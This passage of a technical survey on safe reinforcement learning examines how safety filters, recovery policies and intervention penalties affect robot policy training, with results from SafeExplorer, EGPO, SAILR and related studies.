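The remaining option is to store the proposed action and subtract a penalty from the reward based on the size of the correction. If the policy proposes 1.0 and is corrected to 0.6, it receives the reward for moving at 0.6 minus the penalty, so it does better by proposing 0.6 itself. However, the policy no longer maximises the task reward alone.

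### Why Recovery RL relabels

Thananjeyan and colleagues justify relabelling by treating recovery as part of the robot's surroundings. If $P$ gives the real probabilities of the next state, the task policy faces the modified dynamics

$$P_{\text{rec}}(s'\mid s,a)=\begin{cases}P(s'\mid s,a) & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)\le\varepsilon_{\text{risk}},\\[2pt] P(s'\mid s,a^{\text{rec}}) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

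A relabelled transition is a genuine sample from these dynamics. Without relabelling, the task policy would not learn what follows its unsafe proposals and could keep making them. This explanation fits the ablation on Object Extraction, in which the robot rarely completed the task without relabelling. The ablation covered one simulated task and an off-policy algorithm, so it provides little evidence about on-policy learners.

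The modified dynamics also shift during training because the safety critic and the recovery policy keep learning. A transition from early in training reflects how the recovery policy responded to a proposed action at that time, and the same proposal may now lead to a different next state. Freezing both components after pretraining would remove this problem, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that it modestly reduced performance.

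### Many proposals, one result

Relabelling shows the learner what each proposal leads to, but action aliasing means that many proposals lead to the same result. At 0.5 m from the wall, an accurate critic gives every proposed speed above 0.6 m/s the same value. If the best speed is 0.4 m/s, a policy that proposes 1.0 m/s gets no indication that 0.9 m/s would be a step in the right direction.

The arm loses this information only for motion towards the wall. The filter leaves the speed along the panel unchanged, so the learner can still compare different speeds in that direction. In a corner, where two walls limit the base, the filter can map a wedge of proposed actions to one executed action.

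*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) analyses how aliasing affects two ways of training with a filter that substitutes the nearest safe action. The first treats the filter as part of the environment, as relabelling does, so the task policy outputs the proposed action and the algorithm needs no changes. The second treats the filter as the last layer of the policy, so the policy outputs the executed action and the algorithm differentiates through the filter.

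They proved that the optimal values are the same whether the environment or the policy's own last layer filters the action. If the policy proposes 1.0 m/s and the filter reduces it to 0.6 m/s, the robot moves at 0.6 m/s either way, so both arrangements allow the same behaviours. The proof assumes that every state considered has at least one safe action and that the safe actions form a convex set, which makes the safe action nearest to the proposal unique. It compares only these two arrangements, so it doesn't show whether filtering lowers the best attainable performance.

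The route to the optimum can differ, though. For a deterministic policy, which outputs one action per state, the first arrangement uses the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(s)\;\nabla_{a}Q(s,a^{\text{prop}})\big]$$

and the second uses

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(s)\;\nabla_{a^{\text{prop}}}a^{\text{exec}}\;\nabla_{a}Q(s,a^{\text{exec}})\big].$$

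The middle factor in the second formula is the filter's Jacobian, a matrix that describes how the executed action changes when the proposed one does. When the policy proposes 1.0 m/s towards the wall and 0.4 m/s along the panel, a slightly faster approach changes nothing and a slightly faster slide passes straight through. The Jacobian is therefore

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The zero in the top left keeps everything the critic has learned about approach speed out of the update. However far the critic rates 0.4 above 0.6, the update multiplies that difference by zero.

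In the first arrangement, the gradient vanishes only if the critic is perfectly flat above 0.6. In practice, the critic is a smooth approximation and may slope slightly there, which can be enough to move the policy. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expected aliasing to do more harm when the filter is part of the policy.

For some algorithms, the two arrangements produce the same policy at every step of training. A2C is an example, because it samples actions from its policy and its critic learns only state values. Both arrangements therefore update the log-probability of the proposed action using the same advantages.

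### What penalties restore

A penalty on corrections gives the flat part of the critic a slope. The usual choice is

$$h=w\,\|a^{\text{prop}}-a^{\text{exec}}\|^2.$$

With $w=1$, the penalty is 0.16 for a proposed speed of 1.0 m/s and 0.01 for 0.7 m/s. At 1.0 m/s, lowering the proposed speed reduces the penalty, which pushes the policy to slow down.

Adding this penalty to the reward works when the filter is part of the environment. When the filter is part of the policy, the zero in the Jacobian would cancel the penalty's effect too. Earlier researchers instead added the squared correction to the policy's loss, which bypasses the Jacobian. That term depends only on the current step and is zero once the proposal is safe, so it can lower a proposal to 0.6 but not to 0.4. Markgraf and colleagues proposed a second critic that estimates the discounted sum of future penalties from the proposed action.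 A proposal inside the safe set can still lead to corrections later, so this critic can move the policy away from the boundary.

They tested the arrangements on four simulated problems: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering a point around obstacles, and heating a building cheaply. They ran each version seven times. With A2C, the two arrangements gave the same results, as the theory predicts. With TD3, an algorithm for deterministic policies, placing the filter in the environment was clearly better on every problem except the pendulum, where the other arrangement was slightly better. Several runs with the filter in the policy never converged.

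Both remedies improved the second arrangement on all four problems. The penalty critic did better than the simpler loss term on the pendulum, quadrotor and heating problems, where safety and performance mostly align. The loss term did better on navigation, where the shortest path runs along the edge of the unsafe region, so the best actions are already on the boundary. On each problem, at least one of the improved versions matched or beat the first arrangement with a reward penalty. The improved versions needed 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

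These comparisons use the best of four penalty weights for each method. This makes every method look better than it would on a physical robot, where someone can't try four weights and keep the best. On the pendulum, a larger reward penalty made performance much worse. With A2C, penalties helped considerably on two problems and slightly on the heating problem, but hurt slightly on navigation. Most of the designs described so far use SAC or PPO, which the theory doesn't cover because both modify the basic policy gradient.

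### When a recovery policy shares the trajectory

A filter may change an action for one step, but a recovery policy can control the robot for hundreds of steps, which leaves an on-policy learner with long stretches of data that its own policy did not produce. *SafeExplorer* addresses this case for PPO.

In its setup, an engineer defines a safe region around an upright pose, using the height and tilt of the robot's body. The task policy controls the robot inside this region. When the robot leaves it, a fixed recovery policy takes over until the robot returns or falls. If the learner stores the recovery actions as if the task policy had sampled them, it makes the same mistake as storing the executed speed of 0.6 in the arm example. The gradient terms no longer average to zero, and the update changes the task policy for reasons unrelated to the actions it sampled.

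The usual correction is importance sampling, which weights each step by how likely the task policy was to choose the action, relative to the policy that did choose it. A deterministic recovery policy has no probability density to divide by, so the weight is undefined. *SafeExplorer* leaves the recovery steps out of the policy gradient instead:

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{comp}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[G\sum_t m_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

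Here $m_t$ is 1 if the robot is inside the safe region at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, $J_{\text{comp}}$ is the expected return of the composite policy, and $G$ is the return of the whole trajectory, including the recovery steps. An action that leads to a long recovery is therefore still penalized for it.

The proof starts from the probability of a trajectory, which is the product of the probabilities of its starting state, each action, and each resulting state. The task policy's parameters affect only the probabilities of actions inside the safe region, so the other factors contribute nothing to the derivative.

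### What "unbiased" covers

The proof assumes that the recovery policy does not depend on the task policy's parameters and that the state alone determines when recovery starts. The second assumption excludes many of the mechanisms in earlier sections, including Recovery RL's switch and the CBF filter, which both depend on the proposed action. If a learner dropped every step on which the filter slowed the sanding arm, it would keep only proposals of up to 0.6 m/s, all below the policy's mean of 0.8 m/s, and the gradient would be biased again. For those mechanisms, an on-policy learner can store the proposed action and treat the filter as part of the environment.

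*SafeExplorer* also says that Recovery RL's relabelling causes the bias when an on-policy learner uses it, which seems too broad. If the state alone triggers recovery and the learner stores a fresh proposal from the task policy, that proposal doesn't affect what happens next. Its gradient terms average to zero, so they add noise to the basic policy gradient but no bias. The bias comes from storing the recovery policy's action as if the task policy had chosen it.

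The estimator is unbiased for the composite policy's return, which differs from the return the task policy would get alone. *SafeExplorer* bounds the gap between the two, but at its discount of 0.99 the bound is informative only if the task policy alone would spend less than 1% of its discounted time outside the safe region. The practical algorithm also isn't exactly unbiased, because it keeps PPO's approximations, and dividing by the number of steps inside the safe region adds a small bias that shrinks with larger batches.

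The full method has three further parts. The safe region starts small and grows during training, so the task policy gradually controls more of the robot's motion. A formula replaces the critic's estimate during recovery. If a recovery succeeds after $k$ steps, the value at takeover is

$$V(s_t)=\gamma^k\,V(s_{t+k}),$$

because recovery steps earn no reward during training. On Ant, one of the simulated robots, the average recovery took 159 steps, which leaves about 20% of the value at re-entry. Long recoveries are therefore expensive even when they succeed. The last part is a small imitation term that trains the task policy to copy recovery actions, but only from recoveries that succeeded.

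### Falls on three simulated robots

*SafeExplorer* tested the method in simulation, with ten random seeds per method, on HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane), Ant (a four-legged robot) and a model of Unitree's four-legged Go1. Two baselines used the same recovery policy, safe region and PPO settings. One applied Recovery RL's relabelling, and the other also subtracted a fixed penalty for each recovery step. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, another algorithm for constrained MDPs, had no recovery policy and were given a budget of 0.05 falls per episode.

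| Method | HalfCheetah, falls | Ant, falls | Ant, final reward | Go1, falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without recovery | 3,899 | 37,600 | 259 | 17,458 |
| Relabelling | 1,298 | 51,987 | 76 | 1,753 |
| Relabelling and fixed penalty | 1,135 | 55,202 | 70 | 5,410 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 1,153 | 37,364 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 3,586 | 1,530 | 12,859 |
| Full method | 15 | 866 | 2,698 | 830 |

Plain PPO had 255 times as many falls as the full method on HalfCheetah, 43 times as many on Ant and 21 times as many on Go1. On HalfCheetah, the two constrained methods were about as safe as the full method, but their final rewards were around 2,750, compared with 3,855 for the full method. On Go1, the constrained methods exceeded their budget by a wide margin, and CPO averaged 0.96 falls per episode.

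Ant was the hardest case because its recovery policy was unreliable, with 8.7% of interventions ending in a fall. The full method reached the success threshold in all ten Ant runs, and no baseline ever did. The relabelling baselines fell more often than PPO without recovery. Even after some tuning, the best of them on Ant fell about 15,600 times and earned a reward of 103. These baselines had no safety critic and used an on-policy learner, so this was not a test of Recovery RL as published.

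The ablations don't show that the corrected gradient caused most of this improvement. A version that kept recovery steps in the gradient fell 11 times as often as the full method on HalfCheetah, 5.2 times as often on Ant and 3.4 times as often on Go1, but it also lacked the value formula and the imitation term. The corrected gradient alone, with an ordinary critic, had the lowest reward of any version on HalfCheetah. Adding the value formula raised that reward from 1,982 to 3,870 over five seeds, although the same configuration averaged only 2,608 over ten seeds. The imitation term added 2,524 to the reward on Ant and 1,036 on Go1. Removing the bias was apparently not enough, because the task policy still had little to learn from near the edge of the region.

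### The cost of the recovery policy

The fall counts above exclude falls during the recovery policy's pretraining. That policy learned to stand and stabilise the robot in a separate stage of 3 to 10 million steps, which *SafeExplorer* reports in an appendix but does not include in the main training budget. The next table counts pretraining falls up to the version of the recovery policy that the method used.

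| Robot | Main training steps | Pretraining steps | Falls in main training | Falls in pretraining | Fewer falls than PPO, main training only | Fewer falls than PPO, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 8 million | 5 million | 15 | 168 | 255 times | 21.3 times |
| Ant | 8 million | 3 million | 866 | 17,723 | 43 times | 2.0 times |
| Go1 | 16 million | 10 million | 830 | 5,469 | 21 times | 2.8 times |

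Counting falls in both pretraining and main training, PPO-Lagrangian had fewer than the full method on HalfCheetah (9 against about 183) and on Ant (3,586 against about 18,600). The full method had fewer only on Go1. Someone who already has a good recovery controller, or can train one in simulation and reuse it for many tasks, can reasonably ignore the pretraining falls. They still matter to someone starting from nothing on a physical robot, who would also need 28 to 69 hours of robot time for pretraining and another 44 to 111 hours for the main training. A poor recovery policy can also be worse than none. On a simulated two-legged walker, inadequate recovery policies led to about three times as many falls as plain PPO.

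### Training a drone behind a filter

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues studied a filter that predicts the motion of a small quadrotor, the Crazyflie 2.0, over a short horizon and makes the smallest correction that keeps a safe path available. They changed ordinary PPO training in three ways: the filter corrected actions during training as well as afterwards, the reward included a penalty of $\alpha$ times the squared correction, and each episode began in a state from which the filter could find a safe path.

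In simulation, the drone had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds. The position limits were 5% tighter than the path, so following the path exactly would break the limits. The maximum return was 250. The table compares training with all three changes against training without a filter, where the only safety measure was a fixed penalty for violations.

| Training | Return with the filter on | Return with the filter off | Training steps with a violation |
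|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| All changes, $\alpha=0.1$ | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| All changes, $\alpha=1$ | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| All changes, $\alpha=10$ | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| All changes, $\alpha=100$ | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

The filter nearly eliminated violations during training. The remaining 0.22% came from softening the constraints so that the filter's optimisation always had a solution. Final return was only about 2% higher than that of the best policy trained without a filter. With the filter and safe starts, the policy reached 80% of its final return in a tenth as many steps as with standard training, although each step took about five times as long to compute.

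The weight $\alpha$ had little effect on the return while the filter was on, but a large effect once it was off. With a weight of 1, the policy had the highest return with the filter on and lost most of it without the filter. With a weight of 10, the average return was the same with or without the filter. Similarly, in CBF-RL, the policy trained with only a filter failed most often when run without it. An engineer who looked only at filtered performance would have chosen the weight of 1 and missed how much the policy depended on the filter.

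These weights were fixed, so this isn't a true hybrid, but the sensitivity suggests a use for an adaptive multiplier such as Cirrincione and Fagiolini's, which adjusts the penalty on the distance between a proposed action and the safe set. They did not test whether their multiplier finds a weight that leaves the policy competent without its filter.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also flew a physical Crazyflie, but only after training the policies in simulation with added noise and varied dynamics. Over five flights, with a maximum return of 375, the policy trained with all three changes and $\alpha=1$ averaged 316, compared with 312 for one trained with a fixed violation penalty and 264 for one trained with neither a filter nor a penalty. The flights show that the policies worked on the real drone with its filter running, but not that the filter can protect a drone while it learns, because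 all the training took place in simulation. During that training, 6.3% of the steps for the policy with all three changes still violated a constraint.

### Near-failures the learner doesn't see

An effective filter also keeps the robot out of the states where it could learn to recover from danger. If the filter always stops the sanding arm 0.2 m from the wall, the task policy never learns what to do at 0.1 m, even though a person bumping into the base could push the arm that close. Starting every episode from a safe state removes more of this experience. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues consider the narrower range of states an advantage, because the learner spends its time where the filtered robot will operate. That is reasonable as long as the filter stays on, which they recommend.

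Their results suggest that a lack of near-failures in the training data was not the main reason the policies failed without the filter. Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 10 restored the average return, but 0.22% of steps were still violations. The larger penalty probably worked by discouraging unsafe proposals that had gone unpenalized because of aliasing. It may not have filled the gap in experience, because a policy that proposes safe actions stays in familiar states and rarely needs to know how to return to them. At $\alpha=10$, the standard deviation of the return was 50 without the filter and 14 with it, so some unfiltered flights still went badly.

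The imitation term in *SafeExplorer* supplies some of the missing experience because it uses states outside the safe region that the corrected gradient excludes. With recovery switched off after training, the policy for Ant earned a reward of 3,124 with 90 falls, while the next best version earned 1,215 with 460 falls. On Go1, the policy still earned less without recovery than with it. The imitation term covers only successful recoveries, so the task policy has no example to copy in situations where recovery fails.

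Recovery RL trains the safety critic and the recovery policy on its recorded violations, but not the task policy. The task policy learns about danger only from the results of its own relabelled proposals, so as recovery improves, its training data contain fewer of the failures it would have to avoid on its own.

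## What does intervention do to the cost estimate and the multiplier?

Intervention also removes failures from the cost that sets the Lagrange multiplier. The robot's logs record the cost of executed actions, so they measure how dangerous the composite policy is, and the task policy alone could be far more dangerous.

### A falling multiplier and a dangerous policy

An illustrative case with invented numbers shows the effect. The sanding arm has a budget of 0.05 collisions per episode. Without its filter, the task policy would hit the wall in 40% of episodes, and the filter prevents 95% of those collisions. The measured cost is therefore

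$$0.40\times(1-0.95)=0.02.$$

The cost estimate of 0.02 is below the budget of 0.05, so with a step size of 0.5 the usual update changes the multiplier by $0.5\times(0.02-0.05)=-0.015$. Starting from 1, the multiplier reaches 0 after 67 updates. The learner then optimises reward alone, although the arm would still hit the wall in 40% of episodes without its filter.

In this example, even the worst task policy couldn't push the average cost over budget. If it would hit the wall in every episode without the filter, the measured cost would be $1\times0.05=0.05$, exactly on budget. In general, if a filter prevents a fraction $p$ of violations, a budget of $d$ for the composite policy allows the task policy a violation rate of up to $d/(1-p)$ before filtering, which is 1 here.

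If the learner instead counts each prevented collision as one unit of cost, the measured cost is $0.02+0.38=0.40$, and the multiplier rises by $0.5\times(0.40-0.05)=0.175$ per update. The multiplier keeps rising until the task policy alone would hit the wall in no more than 5% of episodes. With the filter on, the arm would then hit the wall in about 0.25% of episodes.

A high multiplier isn't enough if the cost critic still learns only from actual collisions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the cost advantage as

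$$A_C(s,a)=Q_C(s,a)-V_C(s),$$

which is how much more an action costs than the policy's average in that state. If the filter prevents the collision at every proposed speed, all speeds have the same expected collision cost and an advantage of zero. Multiplying zero by a large $\lambda$ gives the task policy no reason to slow down. Any charge for prevented collisions therefore has to go into the cost critic's training data as well as the multiplier's update.

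### Risk scores that fall as recovery improves

A safety critic that learns from composite data, like the one in Recovery RL (Thananjeyan et al.), has the same problem. Suppose the proposed action rolls the sanding arm towards the wall, after which only a successful recovery can prevent a collision two steps ahead. With a risk discount of 0.8 and a recovery policy that fails half the time, the score is $0.5\times0.8^2=0.32$, which is above the threshold of 0.3, so the recovery policy takes over immediately.

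Later in training, the recovery policy fails only 5% of the time. The same proposal now scores $0.05\times0.8^2=0.032$, so the arm executes it. The arm can explore closer to the wall because the recovery policy is more reliable, but it also depends more on that policy. If the floor gets wet and recovery starts failing half the time again, the critic will keep scoring the proposal at 0.032 until enough new failures correct the estimate.

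SQRL avoids part of this problem because its multiplier also responds to rejected proposals. But its critic estimates the danger of an action when the filter checks every later one. The multiplier therefore responds to the danger of one unfiltered step, which can be much smaller than the danger of running the task policy without a filter.

### When the composite cost is the right one

If the mechanism always stays on, the composite policy's cost is the one that matters. The arm in the example then hits the wall in only 2% of episodes, which is within its budget. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) pairs each task policy with the same filter during training and deployment, and considers this match critical. The policy learns from the consequences of interventions, so it can find strategies that avoid unnecessary ones. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also concludes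 that a policy trained behind a shield still needs it after deployment to guarantee safety.

The composite cost is misleading if the mechanism may fail or if someone plans to remove it. Suppose dirt on a distance sensor makes the filter miss a fifth of collisions instead of a twentieth. The arm's collision rate rises from 2% to 8%, although the task policy hasn't changed, and if the filter fails completely, the rate rises to 40%. With a task policy that would hit the wall in only 5% of episodes without the filter, the same faults would give rates of 1% and 5%. A safer task policy is therefore useful even when nobody plans to switch the filter off.

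The logs can provide an upper limit on the task policy's own violation rate. Until the first intervention in an episode, the robot behaves exactly as it would without the mechanism. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, used this fact to prove that

$$P(\text{violation alone})\le P(\text{violation with mechanism})+P(\text{any intervention}).$$

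In the example, if the filter intervenes only when it prevents a collision, the upper limit is $0.02+0.38=0.40$, which is correct. If unnecessary interventions raise the share of episodes with an intervention to 60%, the limit is 0.62, which is too high, but computing it still doesn't require running the arm without its filter.

### Ways to restore the missing cost

The simplest remedy is to penalise the learner for every intervention. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* describes a version where a person cancels dangerous actions and the learner receives a penalty each time, so it gradually learns to avoid them. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* tested "informed" shields, which penalise blocked actions in a similar way. But the number of interventions is an imperfect measure of how many violations were prevented. If the filter slows the arm on 30 consecutive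 steps near the wall, the learner receives 30 penalties for at most one prevented collision. The penalty is also the same for a reduction from 0.61 to 0.60 m/s as for an emergency stop.

Penalizing the size of the correction distinguishes between those cases. The penalty still needs a suitable weight. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that too small a weight left the quadrotor's policy dependent on its filter. The size of a correction is also a poor measure of the harm it prevents. Slowing the arm by 0.05 m/s might prevent damage to its wrist, while slowing it by 0.4 m/s might only prevent a bump against a cushion.

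A learner could instead predict what the unexecuted action would have cost. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) trains a world model, a network that predicts how states change. The method simulates the task policy several times from the current state and adds up the predicted cost of each run. It then estimates the probability that the task policy would stay safe as the share of runs that stay below a cost limit. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds a cost predictor to DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a world model, and switches to a backup policy if a violation seems likely.

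These methods use the predictions to decide when to intervene, but a Lagrangian learner could also use them to update its multiplier. However, the world model learns from shielded experience, so it has few examples of what happens if the robot continues past the point where the shield would intervene. Prediction errors there could keep the multiplier too high or too low, and the shield would prevent the robot from gathering the experience needed to correct them.

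The last remedy is to use separate multipliers for soft cost and interventions:

$$\mathcal{L}=J-\lambda_C(J_C-d_C)-\lambda_I(J_I-d_I).$$

Here $J_I$ is the expected number of interventions per episode and $d_I$ is its limit. For the arm, $\lambda_C$ could hold the average force cost at 25 while $\lambda_I$ holds the average number of interventions at 5. A rough panel that needs more force would then raise $\lambda_C$ without directly raising the penalty on interventions.

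Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021), in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, used an adaptive multiplier for interventions in games where a computer assists a player. They charged the assistant, which is the one that intervenes, whereas a robot hybrid would charge the task policy. After each step, their rule is

$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\alpha(I-c'),$$

where $I$ is 1 if the assistant overrode the player and 0 otherwise, and $c'$ is the permitted intervention rate. They did not discount interventions because that would allow more of them in longer episodes. With a discount of 0.99, an intervention at step 500 would count for less than a hundredth of one at the start.

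Tan and colleagues also designed a version with a hard limit on interventions, after which the assistant could no longer override the player. That would be unacceptable for the sanding arm, because nothing would protect the wall after the last permitted intervention. Using two multipliers requires two budgets and two sets of gains, which may be difficult to tune, as *LOCU* found with several constraints.

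### A car that relied on its guardian

Expert Guided Policy Optimization (EGPO) combines runtime intervention with a Lagrangian multiplier that penalises interventions. In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) used it to train a simulated car with a guardian, which consists of an expert driving policy and a switch. The switch accepts a proposed action if its probability under the expert policy is at least $\eta$. Otherwise, the expert chooses the action, and the step counts as one takeover.

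The reward after a takeover depends on the expert's driving. If takeovers cost nothing, the learner can therefore get a high reward by proposing such bad actions that the guardian does all the driving. EGPO prevents this by limiting takeovers to an average of 20 steps per episode, in episodes of up to 1,500 steps. An intervention critic $Q_I$ predicts future takeovers. Leaving out SAC's bonus for randomness, the task policy maximises

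$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q_R(s,a^{\text{prop}})-\lambda\,(Q_I(s,a^{\text{prop}})-20)\big].$$

Peng and colleagues found the classical multiplier highly unstable with SAC, so they used the PID rule of Stooke and colleagues. They set the proportional, integral and derivative gains to 5, 0.01 and 0.1, respectively. Each takeover step above the limit therefore adds 5 to the multiplier immediately, while past excess affects it much less at first.

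EGPO also learns from the expert's actions, using conservative Q-learning (CQL). In states where the expert took over, CQL lowers the reward critic's values for the learner's actions and raises them for the expert's.

Peng and colleagues trained the car on 100 road layouts with traffic, cones and broken-down vehicles. Training lasted about 200,000 steps, or 11 hours of driving. They then switched off the guardian and tested the car on 50 new layouts. The table shows averages over five training runs.

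| Method | Successful test drives | Safety cost per test drive |
|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 85% | 0.56 |
| EGPO without the takeover limit | 0% | 1.00 |
| EGPO with a classical multiplier | 67% | 0.59 |
| EGPO with a distance-based switch | 57% | 0.91 |
| EGPO without CQL | 80% | 0.43 |
| EGPO without driving rewards | 79% | 0.43 |
| SAC with a PID multiplier | 65% | 2.21 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 43% | 1.03 |
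| Imitation of recorded expert driving | 57% | 0.13 |
| The expert | 86% | 1.26 |

Without the takeover limit, the policy learned to drive straight towards the edge of the road, where the guardian kept taking over. It failed every test when it had to drive without the guardian. This is similar to the suppressed-cost example, although Peng and colleagues removed the multiplier instead of basing it on collisions. Full EGPO had almost no collisions during training, so a multiplier based only on collisions would probably have dropped to zero and led to much the same result.

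The PID rule raised the success rate from 67% to 85% but hardly changed the safety cost. EGPO succeeded 79% of the time without driving rewards, so much of its performance probably came from the expert's interventions and actions. The car trained to imitate recorded driving had the lowest safety cost but averaged only 15 km/h, compared with 28 km/h for EGPO.

The Lagrangian baselines had no expert, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of a multiplier on takeovers. The takeover-limit ablation tests that benefit more directly. EGPO's training cost also leaves out the expert's training, for which Peng and colleagues used PPO-Lagrangian with very large batches. With experts that succeeded in only 60% or 30% of tests, EGPO earned less reward and had a higher safety cost during training.

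In another experiment, a person replaced the expert. After 15,000 training steps, EGPO succeeded in 90% of test drives, with a total safety cost during training of about 6. SAC with a PID multiplier took 185,000 steps to reach 94%, with a training safety cost of about 453. The experiment covered only one road layout.

EGPO's safety guarantee applies only while the guardian is on, and it is loose. With $\eta$ = 0.05, a discount of 0.99, and an expert that takes an unsafe action once in 1,000 steps, the bound is more than two discounted failures per episode. The tests without the guardian are therefore much more informative about the task policy.

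Reducing takeovers should also make the logs more representative of the task policy. Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, proved that

$$\|d_{\text{comp}}-d_{\text{task}}\|_1\le\frac{\beta\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\pi_{\text{expert}}-\pi_{\text{task}}\|_1.$$

The left side is the difference between the states that the composite policy and the task policy visit. On the right, $\beta$ is the intervention rate, weighted toward states where the expert and the task policy disagree. The left side can't exceed 2, so with a discount of 0.99 and an average difference of 1 between the two policies' action distributions, the bound is informative only if $\beta$ is below about 2%.

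### SAILR: a guarantee without the filter

Wagener and colleagues' algorithm, SAILR, uses a fixed penalty instead of a multiplier, so it isn't a true hybrid. But it has a safety guarantee for the task policy when it runs without intervention.

SAILR compares the risk of the proposed action with that of the backup policy's action. It intervenes if

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a^{\text{prop}})-Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a^{\text{backup}})>\eta.$$

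Each risk is the discounted probability of a violation if the robot takes that action and then follows the backup policy. So if the backup policy is fixed, improving the composite policy doesn't by itself lower the risk of a proposed action.

Suppose the sanding arm's backup policy is to brake, and $\eta$ is 0.08. If braking has a risk of 0.02 and the proposed action 0.15, the difference of 0.13 exceeds $\eta$, so the arm brakes. On an oily floor, braking might have a risk of 0.60 and the proposed action 0.62. Braking would then reduce the risk by only 0.02, so the task policy stays in control. Recovery RL with a threshold of 0.3 would make the opposite choice in both cases. Wagener and colleagues argue that such absolute thresholds can be too conservative in states where the backup policy can't provide safety.

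For the learner, an intervention ends the episode. The learner stores the proposed action with a negative reward, while the backup policy steers the robot to safety. Unconstrained algorithms such as PPO, which Wagener and colleagues used, can train on this data.

For the guarantee, task rewards are between 0 and 1 and the penalty is $-1$. Suppose the learned policy's return on the penalised problem is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Its discounted probability of a violation without intervention is then at most

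$$Q_{\text{risk}}(\text{backup, at the start})+\frac{\sigma+\eta}{1-\gamma}+\varepsilon,$$

where $\sigma$ allows for underestimated risk. The proof uses the earlier inequality between the task policy's violations, the composite policy's violations and interventions. A nearly optimal policy can't trigger many interventions, because it would lose too much reward.

The bound divides the threshold by $1-\gamma$, so it is informative only when the threshold is small. At the discount of 0.99 used in the experiments, a threshold of 0.08 adds 8 to the bound on a probability that can't exceed 1. Wagener and colleagues used thresholds of 0.08 and 0.2 in some experiments, so the bound is uninformative for those. It can be useful with a threshold of zero and an accurate risk estimate.

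The penalty is also reliable only if the task policy always has an action that avoids intervention. Suppose one route earns a reward of 1 but leads to a state where every action triggers an intervention, and the other route earns nothing. With a penalty of $-1$ and a discount of 0.99, the first route has a return of $1-0.99=0.01$, so the best policy takes it. That policy would be unsafe without the intervention mechanism. A larger penalty would fix this case, but discounting can make any fixed penalty too small if the intervention is far enough in the future.

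### SAILR's tests with the mechanism removed

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated robots. A point robot earned reward for moving quickly around a circle but had to stay within a narrower area. HalfCheetah had to run forward while keeping one part of its body within a height range. They compared SAILR with CPO, PPO with a multiplier, and a hybrid that combined the multiplier with a learned filter.

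On the point robot, all three versions of SAILR beat the baselines on reward, safety during training, and safety without intervention. On HalfCheetah, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer training violations than the baselines, and its reward without intervention was similar to CPO's.

In one HalfCheetah version, a simple rule checked whether the next step would break the height limit. The policy had no violations during training but was consistently unsafe without the rule. Versions that planned 16 steps ahead were safe both during training and without intervention. Wagener and colleagues suggest that the one-step rule intervened too late, in states where no action could avoid intervention. As in CBF-RL's tests without a filter, safe training did not guarantee a safe task policy.

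Raising the penalty made HalfCheetah safer without intervention but reduced its reward. A small penalty was enough with the longer planner, while the one-step rule needed a relatively large one. A better intervention rule may therefore make the size of the penalty matter less.

SAILR also had information that the baselines lacked. Some versions used a model of the robot, and another point-robot version estimated risk from 10 million simulated examples, compared with 2 million steps in the main training. The main experiments also treated states near the limit as partly unsafe. Without that extra caution, only the point-robot version with an accurate model combined high reward with safe training.

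### Charging for false alarms and charging twice

Penalizing interventions can also make a task policy too cautious. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) notes that an inaccurate shield may discard safe actions, including the best ones. If training also penalizes each blocked action, the learner may keep avoiding those actions after someone corrects the shield. For example, the sanding arm could learn to leave the edge of a panel unfinished if its filter's margin is too wide.

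SAILR's performance guarantee includes this loss. If its rule would interrupt the best policy with a discounted probability of 5%, the learned policy could lose up to 10% of the maximum possible return, plus any loss from imperfect training. Xue and colleagues describe a similar problem with EGPO's switch, which rejects actions that the expert would rarely choose. If a cautious expert always follows a slow car, the learner can't practise overtaking. Xue and colleagues' alternative intervenes only when the expert predicts that the learner's action would lead to a much lower return.

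A limit on interventions can also be impossible to meet. When Peng and colleagues set $\eta$ to 1, the expert controlled the car at every step, whatever the learner proposed. The multiplier became very large and damaged training. Something similar could happen if the sanding arm had to work so close to the wall that its filter intervened even on a well-chosen path.

Double counting occurs when one event adds to the cost as both a violation and an intervention. In the suppressed-cost example, suppose the filter also intervenes in the 2% of episodes in which it fails to prevent a collision. Adding the 40% of episodes with an intervention to the 2% with a collision gives a cost of 0.42, although the task policy alone would violate the constraint in only 40%. The error would be larger with a less reliable mechanism. In Recovery RL's Object Extraction task, most violations happened during recovery,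 so adding the two costs would count most of them twice. Assigning a cost of one to each episode with a violation, an intervention or both would avoid this.

An intervention can also reduce the task reward, for example by delaying the arm's work, so even one explicit penalty may penalize the intervention twice. Whether the extra penalty helps may depend on the robot, as it did with the fixed penalty for recovery steps in *SafeExplorer*.

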